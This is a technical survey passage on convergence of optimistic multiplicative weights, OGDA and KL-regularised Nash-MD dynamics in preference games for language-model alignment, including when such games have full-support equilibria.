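The dynamics don't drive a tied response's probability back to zero. In this game response 1 always earns zero, which is also the average payoff in self-play, so for small steps its probability barely changes. From (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), play doesn't return to response 1 alone but ends near (0.98, 0.02, 0), as response 2 slowly gains the probability that response 3 loses. With η = 1, response 3's probability takes about 550 steps to halve, or about 5,500 if responses 2 and 3 start at 0.001 each.

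The limit is also harder to predict. From the uniform strategy, play ends near (1/3, 2/3, 0), although the equilibrium closest to the uniform strategy in KL divergence is (1/2, 1/2, 0). Without full support, the equilibrium that starts closest need not stay closest. Here, equilibria with more of response 2 do better against response 3, and the divergence from them falls faster.

An equilibrium is strictly complementary if every action it leaves out earns strictly less than the actions it uses. Goldman and Tucker proved in 1956 that every zero-sum game has at least one such equilibrium. In a preference game, we can construct one by choosing, for each response, an equilibrium that either uses it or strictly beats it, and then averaging these equilibria. A full-support equilibrium is always strictly complementary because it uses every action.

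### A gradient method that converges linearly in every game

Wei and colleagues also studied optimistic gradient descent ascent (OGDA), which adds payoffs to the probabilities instead of multiplying by their exponentials. In self-play on a preference game, the rule is

π = Proj(ρ + ηPπ⁻),
ρ′ = Proj(ρ + ηPπ),

where Proj returns the nearest strategy in ordinary straight-line distance. The learner plays π, and ρ is the strategy that the rule carries from step to step.

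For this rule, Wei and colleagues proved linear convergence in every two-player zero-sum game, from any starting point and with no assumption about the equilibria. With a small enough step size, the squared distance to the nearest equilibrium after t steps is at most

64 × (starting squared distance) × (1 + c)^(−t), where c = min(16η²C²/81, 1/2).

At any distance d from the set of equilibria, the players can move in a direction that improves their payoffs at a rate of at least Cd per unit of movement, where the constant C > 0 depends on the game. Such a constant exists because the payoffs are linear and the strategy space has flat faces. Wei and colleagues constructed an example on a region with a curved boundary in which the squared distance shrinks no faster than order 1/t².

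OGDA avoids the slow stretches of OMWU because its step doesn't depend on how probable an action already is. In the game with ties, starting from (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) with η = 1, OGDA brings the probability of response 3 to exactly zero by the tenth step, while OMWU takes about 550 steps to halve it. OGDA can also raise a response's probability from zero, which no multiplicative rule can do.

Wei and colleagues tested both methods on random games with 32 actions per player, where the equilibrium is almost surely unique. Both converged linearly, and OGDA was generally faster. Chen and colleagues nevertheless rule out OGDA for language models because it has to project onto the set of probability distributions, which doesn't suit a policy stored in a neural network.

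### Convergence of OMWU without conditions on the equilibria

Orabona's theorem applies to more than matrix games. One player chooses a mixed strategy x to minimise a function f(x, y), and the other chooses y to maximise it. The function must be convex in x and concave in y, and its gradient must change at a rate of at most L. If all starting probabilities are positive and the step size is below 1/(3L), OMWU converges to an equilibrium. In a matrix game, L can be the largest absolute payoff. This is at most 1/2 in a preference game, so any step size below 2/3 works.

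The natural way to prove this was to adapt Popov's 1980 proof for OGDA. That proof first shows that the total squared movement is finite, so the steps shrink to zero. It then examines the update at a cluster point, a strategy that play comes arbitrarily close to infinitely often. Since play has almost stopped moving, neither player can gain by deviating from that point.

The last inference fails for OMWU. Its updates change log-probabilities, which come from the gradient of the entropy, and this gradient is infinite at the boundary. When a probability is close to zero, its logarithm can therefore change by a fixed amount at every step while the probability hardly changes. In the earlier example, response 3 starts with a probability of one in a million. This probability grows by about 35% per step, but the first step changes the strategy by less than one part in a million.

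The old argument still shows that all the actions used at a cluster point earn the same payoff, but it doesn't rule out that an unused action could earn more. Orabona notes that Semenov's published 2017 extension of Popov's proof has this gap.

The new argument rules out profitable unused actions at cluster points by contradiction. Suppose a cluster point π̄ has such actions, and let r be their combined probability in the current strategy.

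1. Near π̄, every step multiplies r by at least some fixed factor greater than 1.
2. Such growth requires a KL divergence between successive strategies of at least a constant times r. The total of these divergences over the whole run is finite, so the sum of r over all the steps near π̄ is finite too.
3. π̄ is an equilibrium of the smaller game without the profitable actions. The divergence from π̄ can therefore rise in one step by at most a constant times r, plus a term that also has a finite sum. Once play comes close enough to π̄ late in the run, the possible future rises are too small for it to leave again.
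4. But if play stays near π̄ forever, r keeps growing by the factor in step 1 until it is no longer small, which takes play away from π̄.

So every cluster point is an equilibrium. The divergence of the sequence from an equilibrium has a limit. If that equilibrium is a cluster point, the limit must be zero, so the whole sequence converges to it.

Orabona had worked on the problem on and off since 2022. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro found the boundary argument after he gave it a document containing what he knew. Earlier attempts without the document had failed. The document included an inequality, needed in step 3, for the divergence from a point that is not an equilibrium.

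Part of the result may be older for matrix games. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) credits another paper, besides Daskalakis and Panageas's, with proving that OMWU converges in two-player zero-sum games. Orabona claims to be first for the wider class of convex-concave problems. *Stability and Convergence of Optimistic Exponential Weights with Asymmetric Step Sizes* (2026) proves convergence in zero-sum games for players with different step sizes, provided that the product of the step sizes is small enough and a certain set of possible limits is finite.

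All of this is consistent with the finding that OMWU can be arbitrarily slow. Orabona's theorem gives no convergence rate, and the slow examples concern how far play is from equilibrium after a fixed number of steps.

### Why the full-support proof doesn't extend

Chen and colleagues' proof uses the KL divergence to limit how rare a profitable response can become, and therefore how long it takes to recover. This limit doesn't apply to responses that have zero probability in the equilibrium.

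This can cause a real delay, because play sometimes needs a response that no equilibrium uses. Take the earlier cycle of four responses, where each beats the next and 4 beats 1, with each winner preferred with probability 0.6. Add a fifth response that beats 1 and 3 and loses to 2 and 4, with the same probability for each winner. An equilibrium must now satisfy π₁ = π₃, π₂ = π₄ and π₅ = 0. It must also satisfy π₁ ≤ π₂, since otherwise response 5 would be profitable.

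Suppose play starts at about (0.293, 0.207, 0.293, 0.207) on the first four responses, with a probability of one in a million on the fifth. The first four earn nearly the same payoff, so their probabilities hardly change at first. Response 5 earns about 0.017, so with η = 1 its probability initially grows by a factor of about 1.017 per step, and it peaks at roughly 0.015 after about 640 steps. While response 5 is present, probability shifts from responses 1 and 3 to responses 2 and 4. Eventually this makes response 5 lose, so it dies out, and play settles near (0.207, 0.293, 0.207, 0.293, 0).

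If response 5 instead starts at one in a trillion, the peak comes after about 1,440 steps. The starting KL divergence from every equilibrium is almost the same in both cases, so no bound based on that divergence alone can account for the extra 800 steps.

### Forward-looking multiplicative weights

Other changes to multiplicative weights can make the last iterate converge. *Forward Looking Best-Response Multiplicative Weights Update Methods for Bilinear Zero-sum Games* (2021) introduced a rule in which the learner takes a trial step before each real one, as in the extragradient method, but with a much larger step size for the trial. The trial strategy then puts nearly all its probability on the current best responses. The learner takes the real step from its original strategy, using a small step size η and the payoffs against the opponent's trial strategy.

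In *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics*, Fasoulakis and colleagues show that, when the trial step is large enough, each real step lowers the KL divergence from any equilibrium by at least about

η × (duality gap) − 4η²

for payoffs between 0 and 1. The divergence therefore keeps falling until the duality gap is of order η, whether or not the equilibrium is unique. They prove a geometric rate for the duality gap down to an approximate equilibrium, and a geometric rate to the exact equilibrium if it is unique and η is small enough. In their experiments the method was generally competitive with OGDA and sometimes faster. They also prove that it is not a no-regret algorithm, so it loses a protection that OMWU offers against opponents who don't follow the same rule.

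### The remaining gap

All the results in the table concern the last iterate in two-player zero-sum games.

| Result | Rule | Assumption on equilibria | What converges | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daskalakis and Panageas | OMWU | unique, any support | strategies | none |
| Wei and colleagues | OMWU | unique, any support | KL divergence | linear, after a slower start |
| Chen and colleagues | OMWU in preference games | at least one has full support | KL divergence | linear, after a burn-in |
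| Lazarsfeld and colleagues | OMWU | at least one has full support | KL divergence | linear |
| Orabona | OMWU | none | strategies | none |
| Wei and colleagues | OGDA | none | distance to the nearest equilibrium | linear |
| *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* | forward-looking MWU | none | duality gap, to an approximate equilibrium | geometric |
| *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* | forward-looking MWU | unique | duality gap, to zero | geometric |

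No paper published up to November 2026 appears to give a convergence rate for OMWU in games that have several equilibria, none with full support, such as the five-response game above.

Orabona's proof already provides part of the argument for such a rate. The divergence from every equilibrium stays bounded, so the limit must use every response that any equilibrium uses. If all other responses do strictly worse against the limit, it is strictly complementary, and the calculation near a unique equilibrium should largely carry over. The probabilities of unused responses would go to zero, and the rest would spiral inwards, except in directions along the set of equilibria, where there is no movement. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Call Scale-Invariant Regret Matching* (2026) studies a different learning rule in this way, and its analysis depends on strict complementarity at the limit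 instead of uniqueness.

For OMWU, someone would still have to prove either that play never settles at a tie, such as (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 0) in the five-response game, or that some rate holds there too. *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?* (2026) meets a similar obstacle with another method. It rules out endless drift along the set of equilibria, but proves its rate only when the equilibrium is unique. Any linear rate for OMWU would also have to depend on the starting point, because in the game with ties an unused response can lose to the limit by an arbitrarily small margin.

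## When does a preference game have a full-support equilibrium?

A preference game with three responses has a full-support equilibrium when its majorities form a cycle. In larger games, a cycle is not enough. If the number of responses is even, the preferences must happen to satisfy an equation exactly. If it is odd, the margins must balance, which becomes exponentially unlikely in random games as the number of responses grows.

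In every case we look for a null vector of P (a non-zero vector v with Pv = 0) whose entries are all positive. Dividing v by the sum of its entries gives the equilibrium.

### Three responses

With three responses we can write a null vector down directly:

(P₂₃, P₃₁, P₁₂).

As in the earlier example, each response's weight is the margin between the other two. The first row of P times the vector of these weights is P₁₂P₃₁ + P₁₃P₁₂, which is zero because P₁₃ = −P₃₁. The other rows give zero for the same reason.

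The entries can be probabilities only if they all have the same sign. If all three are positive, response 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1. If all three are negative, the cycle runs the other way, and reversing the sign of the vector gives the equilibrium. If all three contests are ties, every strategy is an equilibrium. No other pattern has a full-support equilibrium.

With three strategies, the size of the margins affects the equilibrium weights but not whether a full-support equilibrium exists. Knebel, Krüger and colleagues (2013), who study the same equations as a model of competing species in *Coexistence and Survival in Conservative Lotka-Volterra Networks*, note that with more than three, the size of the margins can also affect whether one exists.

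If a fair coin decided each of the three pairwise majorities, the chance of a cycle would be 1/4, because two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles. Cycles are rarer when every person has a consistent ranking. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) randomly drew the share of people holding each of the six possible rankings, and about 6% of the resulting populations had cyclic majorities.

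### An even number of responses

Because Pᵀ = −P, the determinant of P satisfies

det P = det Pᵀ = det(−P) = (−1)ⁿ det P.

For odd n, this forces the determinant to be zero, so P always has a null vector. For even n, the determinant is typically nonzero, in which case P has no null vector and the game has no full-support equilibrium.

The determinant of an even-sized skew-symmetric matrix is the square of a simpler quantity, the Pfaffian. To compute it, divide the responses into pairs in every possible way, multiply the margins within each division, and add up the products with suitable signs. For two responses the Pfaffian is just P₁₂, so full support requires a tie. For four responses it is

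Pf(P) = P₁₂P₃₄ − P₁₃P₂₄ + P₁₄P₂₃,

and full support requires these three products to cancel exactly.

An exact clone produces such a cancellation, because two identical rows make the determinant zero. The earlier cycle of four responses also produces one. Each response in that cycle beats the next with probability 0.6, and people split evenly between 1 and 3 and between 2 and 4, so the Pfaffian is P₁₂P₃₄ − P₂₃P₄₁ = 0.01 − 0.01 = 0.

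Suppose the probability that people prefer response 1 to response 2 changes by one percentage point, to 0.61. The Pfaffian becomes 0.001, so the game no longer has a full-support equilibrium. The equilibria are now the mixtures of only responses 1 and 3 in which response 3 is between 1 and 1.1 times as likely as response 1.

A zero Pfaffian is necessary but not sufficient for a full-support equilibrium. For example, a game with a Condorcet winner and two identical losers has a Pfaffian of zero, but its only equilibrium is to always play the winner.

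Kaplansky observed that a preference game with an even number n of responses never has a unique full-support equilibrium. This is because the non-zero eigenvalues of a skew-symmetric matrix come in pairs, so its rank is even. If n is even and the null space contains a strictly positive vector, then the null space has at least two dimensions and the game has infinitely many equilibria.

This parity rule applies only to symmetric games, so it doesn't cover matching pennies. Brandl notes that if all four payoffs of a two-by-two zero-sum game are drawn independently from a normal distribution, the row player's optimal strategy has full support with probability one third.

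### The Pfaffian test for an odd number of responses

For odd n, Pfaffians also give a null vector. Let P₍ᵢ₎ be the matrix that remains after deleting response i, which has even size, and define

rᵢ = (−1)^(i+1) Pf(P₍ᵢ₎).

We can prove that Pr = 0 by adding an exact clone of response i to the game. The enlarged matrix has two identical rows, so its Pfaffian is zero. Expanding that Pfaffian along the clone's row gives Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ rⱼ = 0, which is the i-th entry of Pr = 0.

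If r is not the zero vector, every null vector is a multiple of it, and a full-support equilibrium exists exactly when all entries of r are non-zero and have the same sign. Because the definition of r contains an alternating sign, this means the n Pfaffians must alternate between positive and negative. Brandl credits this test to a 1995 paper by Kaplansky, published fifty years after his first on completely mixed games. If r is zero, the null space has at least three dimensions and the test does not settle the question.

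For three responses, the Pfaffians are single margins, and r is the vector (P₂₃, P₃₁, P₁₂) from above.

For five responses, each entry of r combines three products of two margins. Take the five-way version of rock-paper-scissors, in which each response beats the next two around a circle:

- 1 beats 2 and 3
- 2 beats 3 and 4
- 3 beats 4 and 5
- 4 beats 5 and 1
- 5 beats 1 and 2

If every margin is 0.1, the Pfaffians alternate and each response gets probability 1/5. Now let the margin of response 1 over response 2 be 0.1x instead. Up to a common factor, the null vector becomes

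(1, 1, 2 − x, x, 2 − x).

Full support survives as long as x is below 2, that is, as long as fewer than 70% of people prefer response 1 to response 2. At 65%, the equilibrium is (2/9, 2/9, 1/9, 1/3, 1/9). Above 70%, it is (1/3, 0, 1/3, 1/3, 0). No majority has changed direction, but responses 2 and 5 have dropped out. (The null vector has the wrong sign at 3 and 5, so the signs show that full support has failed but not which responses to drop.)

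Geiger, Knebel and Frey (2018), in *Topologically robust zero-sum games and Pfaffian orientation*, characterise patterns of wins and ties that guarantee full support whatever the margins. The simplest are cycles of odd length in which each response beats the next, loses to the previous one and ties with the rest. In a five-way cycle, the weight of response 1 is P₂₃P₄₅, which is positive for any margins.

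These robust games must have many exact ties once there are more than three responses, so few sets of real preferences will qualify. With five responses, for example, the conditions of Geiger and colleagues allow at most seven decided contests, so at least three of the ten must be ties.

### Condorcet winners, reward models and Smith sets

Some games can be ruled out without using Pfaffians. If a response is a Condorcet winner, always giving it is the only equilibrium, so a game with a Condorcet winner and at least one other response has no full-support equilibrium. This is true even if other responses form a cycle. In an example from Liu and colleagues, responses 1, 2 and 3 form a cycle, and response 4 beats them with probabilities 0.53, 0.52 and 0.51. Always giving response 4 is the unique equilibrium, even though its wins are narrow.

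They also prove a converse, that in a game with no ties and no Condorcet winner, every equilibrium uses more than one response. It must use at least three, because an equilibrium with only two would require them to tie.

Condorcet winners become rare in long lists of responses if people's rankings are random enough. Liu and colleagues suppose that m people rank n responses independently, with no response having a much higher weight than the others. With three people, the probability of a Condorcet winner falls roughly as n^(−1/2), and the rate approaches 1/n as m grows. The probability of some cycle approaches one exponentially fast. Because Condorcet winners are rare, mixed equilibria are the normal case in their model, but a mixed equilibrium may use only three of a hundred responses and so lack full support.

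**Reward models.** The Bradley–Terry model, the usual basis for learning rewards from human comparisons, gives each response a a reward R_a and sets the probability that people prefer a to b at

1 / (1 + exp(R_b − R_a)).

The response with the highest reward, or an equal mixture if several tie for it, is an equilibrium that strictly beats every response with a lower reward. A full-support equilibrium therefore exists only if all rewards are equal, in which case P is zero and every strategy is an equilibrium.

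Liu and colleagues show that, without ties, some reward function orders every pair of responses correctly if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. If there is no cycle, there is a Condorcet winner, which rules out a full-support equilibrium. So, apart from ties, no reward model can represent the preferences in a game with a full-support equilibrium.

**Smith sets.** The Smith set is the smallest non-empty set of responses in which every member beats every response outside the set. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only member of the Smith set. In the earlier game with a bad fourth response, the Smith set consists of the three responses in the cycle.

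Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, use the fact that no equilibrium gives any probability to responses outside the Smith set. An equilibrium of the game restricted to this set is also an equilibrium of the full game, because no response in the set earns more than zero against it and every response outside the set loses to each response it uses. This equilibrium therefore strictly beats every response outside the set, and no equilibrium can use a response that another equilibrium strictly beats.

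Full support therefore requires the Smith set to contain every response. When there are ties, it also requires every win to belong to a cycle, which is a stronger condition. Suppose a beats b, and group b with every response that b can reach through a chain of wins. No member of this group beats an outsider. At a full-support equilibrium, the group's total payoff, weighted by the equilibrium probabilities, is zero. Contests inside the group cancel, so its contests with outsiders must also add up to zero. The group wins none of those contests, so they must all be ties. Since a beats b, a must be in the group, so a chain of wins leads from b back to a.

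This rules out the earlier game in which response 1 ties with 2 and 3 while 2 beats 3. Its Smith set contains all three responses, but no chain of wins leads from 3 back to 2.

### When the Smith set contains everything

Even a cycle through every response does not guarantee full support. Knebel and colleagues analyse a game with four competitors. In preference terms, response 1 beats 2 and 3, response 2 beats 3 and 4, response 3 beats 4, and response 4 beats 1. The cycle from 1 to 2 to 3 to 4 and back to 1 includes every response, so the Smith set contains all four.

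If every margin is 0.1, the only equilibrium is (1/3, 1/3, 0, 1/3). Response 3 beats response 4 but loses to 1 and 2, so it earns −1/30 against this mixture. Setting the Pfaffian to zero gives the condition for full support:

P₁₂P₃₄ = P₁₃P₂₄ + P₄₁P₂₃.

With the other five margins at 0.1, the right side is 0.02, so response 1 must beat response 2 by exactly 0.2. The table shows how the equilibrium changes around this value.

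| Probability that people prefer 1 to 2 | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 0.69 | (10/39, 10/39, 0, 19/39) |
| 0.70 | every mixture of (1/4, 1/4, 0, 1/2) and (1/3, 0, 1/3, 1/3) |
| 0.71 | (1/3, 0, 1/3, 1/3) |

Response 3 is missing from the equilibrium on one side of the critical value, 0.70, and response 2 is missing on the other. All four responses appear only at 0.70, where any mixture that puts positive weight on both endpoints has full support. Responses 1 and 4 appear throughout, although response 4 beats only one of the other three responses when the margins are equal.

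### How often do random games qualify?

Brandl proved that a random preference game has a full-support equilibrium with probability 2^(−(n−1)) if n is odd and zero if n is even.

The formula requires the distribution of P to be regular and symmetric. It is regular if the equilibrium is unique with probability one. It is symmetric if, for any group of responses, reversing every contest between the group and the rest gives a game as likely as the original. Independent normal margins with mean zero satisfy both conditions, but the margins need not be independent or identically distributed.

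For odd n, the proof uses the signs of the null vector v of P, which with probability one is unique up to scale and has no zero entries. Reversing every contest between a group S and the rest changes the null vector only by flipping the signs of its entries in S. By symmetry, all 2ⁿ sign patterns are equally likely. Since v and −v count as the same null vector, the patterns form 2^(n−1) equally likely pairs, and the signs all agree in only one pair.

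Brandl extends the argument to smaller supports. Each set with an odd number of responses has probability 2^(−(n−1)) of being the equilibrium's support, and a set with an even number is never the support. A Condorcet winner is a support of one response, and there are n such sets, so for odd n a Condorcet winner is n times as likely as full support.

| Responses | Probability of full support | Probability of a Condorcet winner |
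|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 75% |
| 5 | 6.25% | 31% |
| 11 | 0.098% | 1.1% |
| 101 | 7.9 × 10⁻³¹ | 8.0 × 10⁻²⁹ |

In large random games, the Smith set almost never prevents full support. With 11 responses and each majority decided by a fair coin, the Smith set contains all 11 at least 97.8% of the time, but only about one game in a thousand has a full-support equilibrium. Nearly all the others lack one because their margins don't balance in the way full support requires.

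A typical equilibrium of a large random game uses about half the responses. For n = 101, the number of responses used under Brandl's conditions has a mean of 50.5 and a standard deviation of about 5. Zhou (2026), in *Equilibrium Fluctuations and Exact Ties in Random Matrix Games*, proved a related result for non-symmetric square games with payoffs drawn independently from a symmetric distribution of finite variance. The number of actions each player uses is again close to n/2, but its variance is about n/8, half that of a random subset, which gives a standard deviation of about 3.6 for n = 101.

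Many of those actions have little weight. Zhou shows that the sum of the squared probabilities is close to π/n (where π is 3.14…), the same as for a uniform mixture of n/π actions. In a game with 101 actions per player, the mixture uses about 50 actions but is as concentrated as a uniform mixture of 32.

Of Brandl's assumptions, symmetry is the least plausible for human preferences. It requires that reversing all of a response's contests leave the game equally likely, which rules out any general tendency for good responses to beat bad ones. If we draw Bradley–Terry rewards at random from a continuous distribution, the equilibrium is unique but the probability of full support is zero. For three responses, Liu and colleagues found a 6% probability of full support, compared with Brandl's 25%, which also suggests that consistent individual rankings make full support rarer.

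### One equilibrium or infinitely many?

Chen and colleagues describe infinitely many equilibria as typical, while Brandl proves that a continuous random game almost always has just one. The parity rule partly reconciles the two claims. When n is even, every game that meets Chen and colleagues' full-support assumption has infinitely many equilibria, but almost no even-sized game meets that assumption.

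Their test games have n = 10 or 100 responses, both even numbers, and they build each matrix around m randomly chosen equilibria, with m between 0 and n/2. They remark that the full-support assumption can fail when m = 0. By the parity rule, it then fails with probability one, because nothing forces a random matrix of even size to have a null vector. The runs with m = 0 still converge, as expected from the results for games with a unique equilibrium.

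Preferences measured from a finite number of votes are not continuous, and how common coincidences are depends on whether the number of votes is odd or even. Brandl reports a 1997 theorem by Laffond and colleagues that a symmetric zero-sum game has a unique equilibrium if every payoff between different actions is an odd integer. Suppose each pair of responses receives an odd number of votes, and voters cannot abstain. If k of m voters prefer a to b, the margin is (2k − m)/(2m), an odd number divided by 2m. Multiplying the matrix by twice the least common multiple of the vote totals turns every margin into an odd integer without changing the equilibria, so the equilibrium is unique.

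Full support is then impossible with an even number of responses. The number of ways to divide n responses into pairs is (n − 1)(n − 3)⋯3 × 1, which is odd. The Pfaffian of the rescaled matrix is a sum of that many odd products, so it is an odd integer and cannot be zero. Two responses cannot tie under this scheme, even if they are identical, because an odd number of voters must give one of them a majority.

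With an even number of votes, exact ties occur. If ten people each choose at random between two equally good responses, they split five to five about 25% of the time. A matrix estimated from only a few votes per pair can easily have many equilibria, but it may have none with full support.

Chen and colleagues' theorem does not assume a unique equilibrium, so it helps with coarse data that contain ties as well as with exact duplicates. When preferences among distinct responses are finely measured, a game with full support will almost always have an odd number of responses and one equilibrium. For these games, the main gain from the theorem is the rate's better dependence on ε.

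### Errors in the estimated preferences

In practice, P is an estimate, so a full-support equilibrium may exist under the estimated preferences but not the true ones, or the reverse. If n is odd and the full-support equilibrium is unique, one still exists after small errors in P. The entries of r are sums of products of margins, so they vary continuously with P, and if all are positive, they stay positive under small enough changes.

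We can quantify "small enough" with the constant C from Chen and colleagues' theorem, which compares the largest payoff against a strategy with the strategy's distance from equilibrium. Suppose no entry of P changes by more than e. If every response earns zero against a strategy in the new game, then every response earns between −e and e against it in the old game. The strategy's probabilities therefore differ from the old equilibrium's by at most e/C in total. A strategy that leaves out a response differs by at least 2ε in total, because at least ε of probability must move from that response to others. The equilibrium moves continuously as the errors grow from zero, and it cannot reach the boundary, where some response has probability zero, while e is below 2εC.

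In the running three-response game, with ε = 1/6 and C = 0.15, this guarantees full support for errors of up to five percentage points. The true limit is ten points, the size of the smallest margin, because an error that large could turn the closest majority into a tie. Polling about 100 people per pair would usually identify that majority correctly.

With five responses, whether a full-support equilibrium exists depends on the sizes of the majorities as well as their directions. In the five-way version of rock-paper-scissors, if all the other majorities are 60%, the full-support equilibrium disappears once more than 70% of people prefer response 1 to response 2. The choice of payoff can also matter. Shi and colleagues consider games whose payoff is a transformed preference probability, such as its log-odds, log(t/(1 − t)). If 69.5% of people prefer response 1 to response 2 and the other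 majorities are still 60%, the original game has a full-support equilibrium. The log-odds game does not, because its margin of 1 over 2 is 2.03 times the other margins, which exceeds the limit of 2.

The Smith-set obstacle is more robust to estimation error than full support is. Its proof uses only which option wins each pairwise majority. Every option outside the Smith set therefore still gets probability zero under any estimate that preserves those majorities, provided the estimated probabilities of preferring a to b and b to a sum to one. Shi and colleagues warn that several preference models in practical use do not guarantee that sum. When the probabilities do not sum to one, the game is not symmetric, and options outside the Smith set can get positive probability.

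For even n, almost any error destroys full support, because full support requires the Pfaffian to be exactly zero. The same can happen for odd n if the game has several equilibria. Knebel and colleagues give a five-competitor game in which all five coexist only when one payoff takes a single exact value. At that value, every Pfaffian in r is zero.

The direction of an error can decide whether a game has a full-support equilibrium. Suppose the running example includes three copies of response 3, making five responses in total. This game has many full-support equilibria. If people turn out to have slight preferences among the copies, and those preferences form a cycle, there is still a full-support equilibrium, which divides the probability of 1/6 among all three copies. If one copy beats the other two, it gets the whole 1/6, and the game no longer has a full-support equilibrium.

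A small error can also add a response to the equilibrium. Zhou gives a four-action symmetric game whose equilibria are mixtures of the first two actions. If the payoff between those two changes by an arbitrarily small amount t, the only equilibrium is (2, 1, t, 0)/(3 + t), which also uses the third action.

The loss of full support may take a long time to affect the learning dynamics. In the four-response game from Knebel and colleagues, full support requires people to prefer response 1 to response 2 with probability 0.70. If the true figure is 0.69, response 3 earns about −0.0026 against the equilibrium, so with η = 1 its probability takes about 270 steps to halve. If the figure is 0.699, halving takes about 2,800 steps. In Knebel and colleagues' simulations of finite populations, the time until the first extinction likewise grew in inverse proportion to the distance from the critical value.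 A training run much shorter than these times would look as if the game had full support.

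## Can regularisation supply full support when the game lacks it?

A KL penalty can turn any preference game into a new game with exactly one equilibrium, which has full support. The penalty penalises both players for departing from a reference policy that gives every response positive probability. Plain multiplicative weights then converges to the new equilibrium at a linear rate. However, this equilibrium is almost never an equilibrium of the original game, and the question of full support arises again for methods that correct this.

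### The regularised game

Let μ be the reference policy, usually the language model as it was before preference training. In the KL-regularised game, a player who uses π against σ receives

πᵀPσ − β KL(π‖μ) + β KL(σ‖μ),

where β > 0 is the weight of the penalty. Each player pays for her own divergence from μ and collects the opponent's payment, so the game is still zero-sum.

Her best reply to σ maximises the first two terms. At the maximum she cannot gain by moving a little probability from one response to another, so (Pσ)_a − β log(π_a/μ_a) must be the same for every response a. At an equilibrium where both players use π, this becomes

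π_a = μ_a exp((Pπ)_a / β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Since π appears on both sides, one has to solve for it numerically.

The exponential is always positive, so the equilibrium gives positive probability to every response that μ does, whatever the preference matrix. It gives zero probability to all other responses, because putting any probability on them would make the penalty infinite.

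Munos and colleagues prove that this equilibrium exists and is unique. For uniqueness, suppose π and σ both satisfied the condition. Take logarithms, subtract one condition from the other, multiply by π_a − σ_a and sum over the responses. The result is

KL(π‖σ) + KL(σ‖π) = (π − σ)ᵀP(π − σ) / β = 0,

where the last step uses skew-symmetry. Both divergences are therefore zero, so π = σ.

### How far the equilibrium moves

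Averaging the logarithm of the equilibrium condition over π gives the payoffs in the original game:

(Pπ)_a = β (log(π_a/μ_a) − KL(π‖μ)).

When the reference μ has full support, the regularised equilibrium π is an equilibrium of the original game only if μ already was one. If π were an equilibrium of the original game, its full support would make every payoff zero, which requires π = μ.

The table shows the bias in the running three-response game with a uniform reference. The last two columns measure each strategy in the original game.

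| Penalty weight β | Equilibrium | Duality gap | KL divergence from π* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.31, 0.35, 0.34) | 0.074 | 0.086 |
| 0.1 | (0.24, 0.48, 0.28) | 0.063 | 0.042 |
| 0.01 | (0.32, 0.51, 0.17) | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| 0 (original game) | (0.33, 0.50, 0.17) | 0 | 0 |

The uniform reference has a duality gap of 0.067. With β = 0.1, the penalised equilibrium is about halfway to π* in KL divergence but hardly less exploitable than the reference, since always giving response 2 beats it 53% of the time. With β = 1, the penalised equilibrium is more exploitable than the reference.

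A small enough β makes the gap as small as we like. By the formula above, no payoff exceeds β log(1/μ_a), so with a uniform reference over n responses the gap is at most 2β log n. If the original game has many equilibria, the regularised equilibrium approaches the one with the smallest KL(π‖μ) as β goes to zero, even without full support. In the game where response 1 ties with 2 and 3 while 2 beats 3, a uniform reference leads to (1/2, 1/2, 0), whereas OMWU from the uniform strategy ends near (1/3, 2/3, 0).

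A response that loses to the others by a margin g keeps a weight of order exp(−g/β). In the earlier four-response game, the bad fourth response has g = 0.4. With a uniform reference, its probability is about 0.6% when β = 0.1 and about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ when β = 0.01. The support is full in both cases, but at β = 0.01 no practical amount of sampling would produce the fourth response.

Responses that lose only narrowly have the opposite problem of getting too much probability. If the fourth response loses with probability 0.51, no equilibrium of the original game uses it, yet with β = 0.1 it gets 24% of the probability, more than response 1's 19%.

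### Why plain multiplicative weights now converges

Multiplicative weights for the regularised game adds a pull towards the reference. Writing θ_μ for the log-weights of μ, the update is

θ′ = (1 − ηβ)θ + ηβθ_μ + ηPπ.

For infinitely small steps, the divergence from the regularised equilibrium π_β changes at the rate

−β (KL(π_β‖π) + KL(π‖π_β)).

The payoffs don't change the divergence, as in the original game with full support, but the penalty makes it fall at a rate of at least β. This bound doesn't depend on the smallest equilibrium probability, so a response with weight 10⁻¹⁸ doesn't slow the guaranteed convergence as it would for OMWU.

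The update also multiplies the influence of every earlier payoff by 1 − ηβ at each step, whereas OMWU never discounts old payoffs. As a result, if play starts at the reference, no log-weight moves more than 1/(2β) from its starting value, and no response's probability falls below μ_a e^(−1/β).

Finite steps still cause an outward drift of order η², while the regularisation's pull is of order ηβ, so η has to be small compared with β. *COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2026) proves that each step multiplies the divergence by at most 1 − ηβ/2 when η is at most β/(β² + 0.5). For β = 0.1, the largest η this allows is about 0.196, and at that value the divergence is guaranteed to halve about every 70 steps.

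### Nash-MD

The first of these algorithms for language models, Nash-MD, changes the opponent. Each step has two parts:

1. Mix the current policy with the reference by averaging their log-weights: θ_mix = (1 − ηβ)θ + ηβθ_μ.
2. Take a multiplicative-weights step from the mixture, using the payoffs against the mixture: θ′ = θ_mix + ηPπ_mix.

The ordinary update above differs only in using the payoffs against π itself. Munos and colleagues prove that each Nash-MD step satisfies

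KL(π_β‖π′) ≤ (1 − ηβ) KL(π_β‖π) + 2η².

The step size must shrink over time because of the error term 2η². With η = 2/(β(t + 2)) at step t, the divergence after T steps is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)). For β = 0.1, this bound takes 80,000 steps to reach 0.01. The bound holds for the last iterate, needs no condition on the original game, and has no constant that grows as the reference's smallest probability shrinks. However, it guarantees convergence only to the regularised equilibrium.

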